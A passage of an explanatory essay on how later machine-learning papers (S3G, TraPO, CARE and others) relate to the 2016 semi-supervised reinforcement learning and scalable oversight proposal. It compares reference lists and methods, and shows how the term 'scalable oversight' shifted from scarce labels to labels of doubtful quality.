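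Christiano's formula can still give a rough comparison if each question counts as one episode. TraPO's larger run totals 16,000 + 1,000 × 4,000, or about 4.0 million, compared with 45.0 million for labelling all 45,000 questions. But training on the 4,000 labelled questions alone also totals about 4.0 million, and it scored only 2.5 points less than TraPO. Because the formula gives each label 1,000 times the weight of a question, the unlabelled questions add almost nothing to the total, and nearly all of the saving comes from using fewer labels.

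Voting also requires short answers that a program can compare. Eight attempts at a sum may agree on 15, but eight plans for cleaning an office would probably all differ, so none would have a majority.

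## Which later papers cite the 2016 proposal

A later method may resemble the 2016 proposal because its developers had read Christiano's essay or "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They may instead have read work by someone else who had, or started from the same older ideas. Reference lists help tell these cases apart, though not always.

### Five reference lists

The table covers five papers on learners that receive a reliable reward for only part of their experience. An intermediary here is either the paper by Finn and colleagues or the 2017 paper on human preferences.

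| Paper | Its name for the problem | Cites either 2016 text? | Cites an intermediary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3G, 2016 | Semi-supervised reinforcement learning | Yes, both, for the idea itself | It is one |
| Active reinforcement learning, 2016 | Active reinforcement learning | No | No |
| Robot arm with a fixed log, 2020 | Semi-supervised reward learning | No | No |
| TraPO, 2025 | Semi-supervised RLVR | No | Yes, S3G |
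| CARE, 2026 | Reinforcement learning with active verifiable rewards | No | No |

One paper cites the 2016 texts for semi-supervised reinforcement learning, one cites only an intermediary, and three cite neither. None cites "Concrete Problems" only for another topic, such as reward hacking.

These counts can't be used to estimate what share of the field's papers cite the 2016 proposal. The five papers were chosen because they address similar problems to the proposal's, and none of them is about human comparisons or ensembles. Even in a random sample, one paper in five citing the proposal would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

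The one clear, direct citation is in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, where Finn and her co-authors write that Christiano and Amodei's group had already discussed the idea as "a compelling research direction". But they study rewards that are missing in some environments, rather than in some episodes as in the proposal, so they don't try to reduce the number of labels.

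A keyword search would be a poor substitute for reading the reference lists, as the names in the table show. The 2020 title, "Semi-supervised reward learning", nearly matches a heading in "Concrete Problems", "Semi-supervised or active reward learning", but Konyushkova and colleagues cite neither 2016 text. Anyone who combined semi-supervised learning with reward learning could have come up with the same name.

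### What a citation can mean

TraPO's only link to the 2016 proposal is one citation of S3G in an appendix. There, Yang and colleagues describe S3G and four other papers as early work that combined ordinary rewards with self-supervised signals, or with pseudo-rewards "derived from environment dynamics or intrinsic motivation". This describes S3G poorly, because S3G infers its reward from the agent's own successful runs in labelled environments. Judging by their titles, the other four papers cover a different subject, evaluating or learning policies from data that other policies collected.

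The error affects what Yang and colleagues present as new. They say that earlier methods typically treated labelled and unlabelled signals independently, whereas TraPO uses the labelled data to steer what the model learns from the unlabelled data. TraPO's way of selecting questions is new, but S3G, which the TraPO paper cites, applied a similar general principle in 2016. It used labelled runs to determine the reward for the agent's learning elsewhere.

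Shen and colleagues cite the 2017 preferences paper in their first paragraph, along with three later papers, as background on RLHF. Their method came mainly from classical experimental design. Counting every citation of the 2017 paper as a link to the 2016 proposal would include many background citations like this one.

Wang and colleagues cite TraPO and compare CARE with a random-label baseline, which they describe as an adaptation of semi-supervised methods like TraPO. The baseline lacks TraPO's main idea, its filter for majority votes, so CARE's lead over the baseline is not evidence that CARE beats TraPO.

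A search for "Finn et al., 2016" can turn up citations of a different paper. Finn was also the first author of *Guided Cost Learning*, a 2016 paper about learning a reward from demonstrations. Konyushkova and colleagues cite that paper, so the search would mistake their citation for a link to semi-supervised reinforcement learning, when it refers to a tool that S3G uses.

### Links through people

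Researchers may have known of the proposal without citing it. Krueger and three colleagues presented a paper at a 2016 workshop, months after the essay appeared, that cited neither 2016 text. One of the four, Jan Leike, wrote the 2017 preferences paper with Christiano and Amodei soon afterwards. The Future of Life Institute funded both the workshop paper and Christiano's research. At least one of the four had probably heard of the proposal by the time of the workshop.

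Even if the researchers had heard of Christiano's proposal, they may not have got the idea from it. Their grant number begins with 2015, which suggests that the project had funding before he published his essay. They may have arrived at the problem first and seen no reason to credit a later text. Reference lists can't settle this, but drafts, grant proposals or the researchers themselves might.

The S3G paper cites "Concrete Problems" and is also linked to it through Pieter Abbeel, one of the S3G paper's five authors. He listed OpenAI as a second affiliation, and OpenAI had announced "Concrete Problems" in June 2016.

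The 2020 robot-arm paper has a weaker link of the same kind. Konyushkova and colleagues mention "the important case of learning from limited reward supervision" and cite a 2019 paper on training robots without hand-written rewards. Two of the 2019 paper's five authors, Finn and Sergey Levine, had also worked on S3G. Some of the 2016 idea may have reached the robot-arm project this way, even though the robot-arm paper cites neither the 2016 texts nor S3G.

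### A common source before 2016

The 2016 texts combined existing ideas, which later researchers could have taken from the original sources. In several cases, their reference lists show that they did.

Self-training, in which a model is trained on its own predictions, is the oldest of them. Konyushkova and colleagues trace it to a 1965 paper by H. Scudder on pattern-recognition machines. Their method of splitting the data in half draws on co-training, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced in a 1998 paper that Yang and colleagues also cite.

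Active learning has a similar history. Wang and colleagues review several ways of choosing what to label, including *expected model change*, which selects the example whose label would alter the model most and for which they cite a 2013 source. CARE's central measure, the difference a true answer would make to the training signal, is closely related. A researcher applying the older rule to reasoning models could have arrived at something like CARE without reading anything about AI safety. For comparisons, Shen and colleagues cite a 2011 method for choosing informative examples that already applied to preferences.

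Krueger and colleagues identified their version of the multi-armed bandit as a special case of *partial monitoring*, an older framework for learners that get only limited feedback on their actions. Each arm counts as two actions, one with a query and one without, and the feedback is either the reward or a blank. They cite work on partial monitoring from 2001. By 2013, other researchers had sorted such problems into four classes (trivial, easy, hard and hopeless) according to how fast the unavoidable loss grows. An ordinary bandit is easy in this scheme, but a bandit with a penalty for each query is hard.

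The clearest source shared by the two 2016 papers is *Active Reward Learning*, a 2014 paper on human feedback for robots by Christian Daniel and colleagues. In its experiments, people rated how well a robot grasped objects, and the algorithm used active learning. Krueger and colleagues say the paper has the same motivation as their own, and Amodei and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their proposal. The 2016 papers could therefore resemble each other even if neither influenced the other.

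Scholars face a similar problem when they work out which manuscript was copied from which. They give most weight to shared mistakes, because two scribes can easily arrive at the same correct reading independently. Pseudo-labels and well-chosen queries are similarly weak evidence of influence, since anyone short of labels might think of them. Christiano's safety argument, in which easily obtained approval is evidence and not the goal, is more distinctive. A later paper that repeated it without a citation was probably influenced by the essay, directly or indirectly.

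The five papers give other reasons for their work. Finn and colleagues want robots that keep learning after deployment, when nobody is measuring their reward. Krueger and colleagues begin with the problem that reward functions are hard to write and that supplying rewards by hand is laborious. Konyushkova and colleagues point out that rewards are seldom available in practice, and both papers on reasoning models stress the cost of known answers. Even the S3G paper, which cites the proposal explicitly, took up the setting but not the main safety argument for studying it.

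### Claims to be first

Three of the five papers claim to be the first of their kind. These claims help explain the missing citations, because researchers who define their problem narrowly have fewer predecessors to discuss.

Finn and colleagues call S3G the first algorithm for semi-supervised reinforcement learning, but later in the paper they limit the claim to practical algorithms with "large, expressive function approximators", such as neural networks. The limited claim is easier to defend, because Krueger's agents were also doing semi-supervised reinforcement learning in 2016 under Christiano's definition, though in bandits and small environments that didn't need a neural network. Daniel's robot could also reasonably count as an earlier example under a broad definition.

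Yang and colleagues describe TraPO as the first exploration of semi-supervised learning in RLVR. They credit DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, with pioneering RLVR, and TraPO followed in December of that year, so others had little time to try it first. The claim may well be true, but RLVR is a new setting for an older problem.

Wang and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to pose the problem of active label acquisition for RLVR. They cite a January 2026 paper with "query selection for RLVR" in its title, which they describe as filtering data to make training more stable. In this field, "query" can mean either a training question or a request for a label, so the title alone doesn't refute their claim.

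Wang and colleagues also distinguish their problem from semi-supervised RLVR, where the labelled questions are fixed in advance. But the 2016 proposal already covered requested labels as well as random ones, so the problem they present as new is close to the older one, but applied to language models and known answers.

### The changing meaning of "scalable oversight"

Searching for *scalable oversight*, the proposal's original heading, would also miss most of these papers. "Concrete Problems" used the term for the problem of good checks that take too much effort to use often. Researchers now mostly use it for supervising work that people can't judge reliably on their own, however much time they have.

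The two problems need different solutions. If the owner needs three hours to inspect the office, a robot that learns from 200 inspections instead of 10,000 solves her problem. If the robot rewires the server room and she knows nothing about wiring, 10,000 of her verdicts may be no better than 200, so she needs help judging the work. The robot might split the job into steps she can check, another AI system might point out flaws, or two systems might argue opposite sides in front of her.

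Christiano was already working on both the scarcity and the quality of labels at the time, since he also proposed that evaluators get help from other AI systems. OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong experiments used plentiful but poor labels, so they belong to the newer problem of label quality.

As "scalable oversight" increasingly referred to the harder problem, work on the problem of expensive labels continued under other names, such as active learning and semi-supervised RLVR. A survey of scalable oversight organised around task decomposition, AI feedback and debate could reasonably leave out TraPO and CARE, although both are closer to the setting Amodei and colleagues defined.

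### Counting citations and counting methods

Suppose someone wanted to score the 2016 proposal by what came after it. The result would depend heavily on what they counted:

| What counts | Papers out of five |
|---|---|
| Cites a 2016 text for the idea | 1 |
| Cites one directly or through one other paper in the table | 2 |
| Cites one directly or through up to two others in the table | 3 |
| Combines rarely seen rewards with learning from unlabelled experience | 5 |
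| Also lets the learner choose its labels | 2 |

The third row includes CARE, which cites TraPO, which cites S3G, which cites the 2016 texts. This chain is weak evidence that the original idea reached CARE, because TraPO describes S3G incorrectly. Counting longer and longer chains would eventually connect almost any two machine learning papers.

The five in the fourth row is unsurprising because the sample consists of papers on similar problems. The last row is more informative. Neither of the two papers whose learners choose their labels, active reinforcement learning and CARE, cites the 2016 texts or an intermediary. In this small sample, a citation count therefore misses both papers on the version of the proposal that Amodei and colleagues found most interesting.

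Neither counting citations nor counting similar methods measures influence well. Citation counts miss ideas that spread through colleagues and conversations, and they include references that are mistaken or customary. Similar methods may have come from active learning or self-training rather than from the proposal. Methods are the better guide to the narrower question of whether anyone later worked on the problem, because an agent that learns from 200 inspections is equally useful whether or not its designers had read Christiano's essay.
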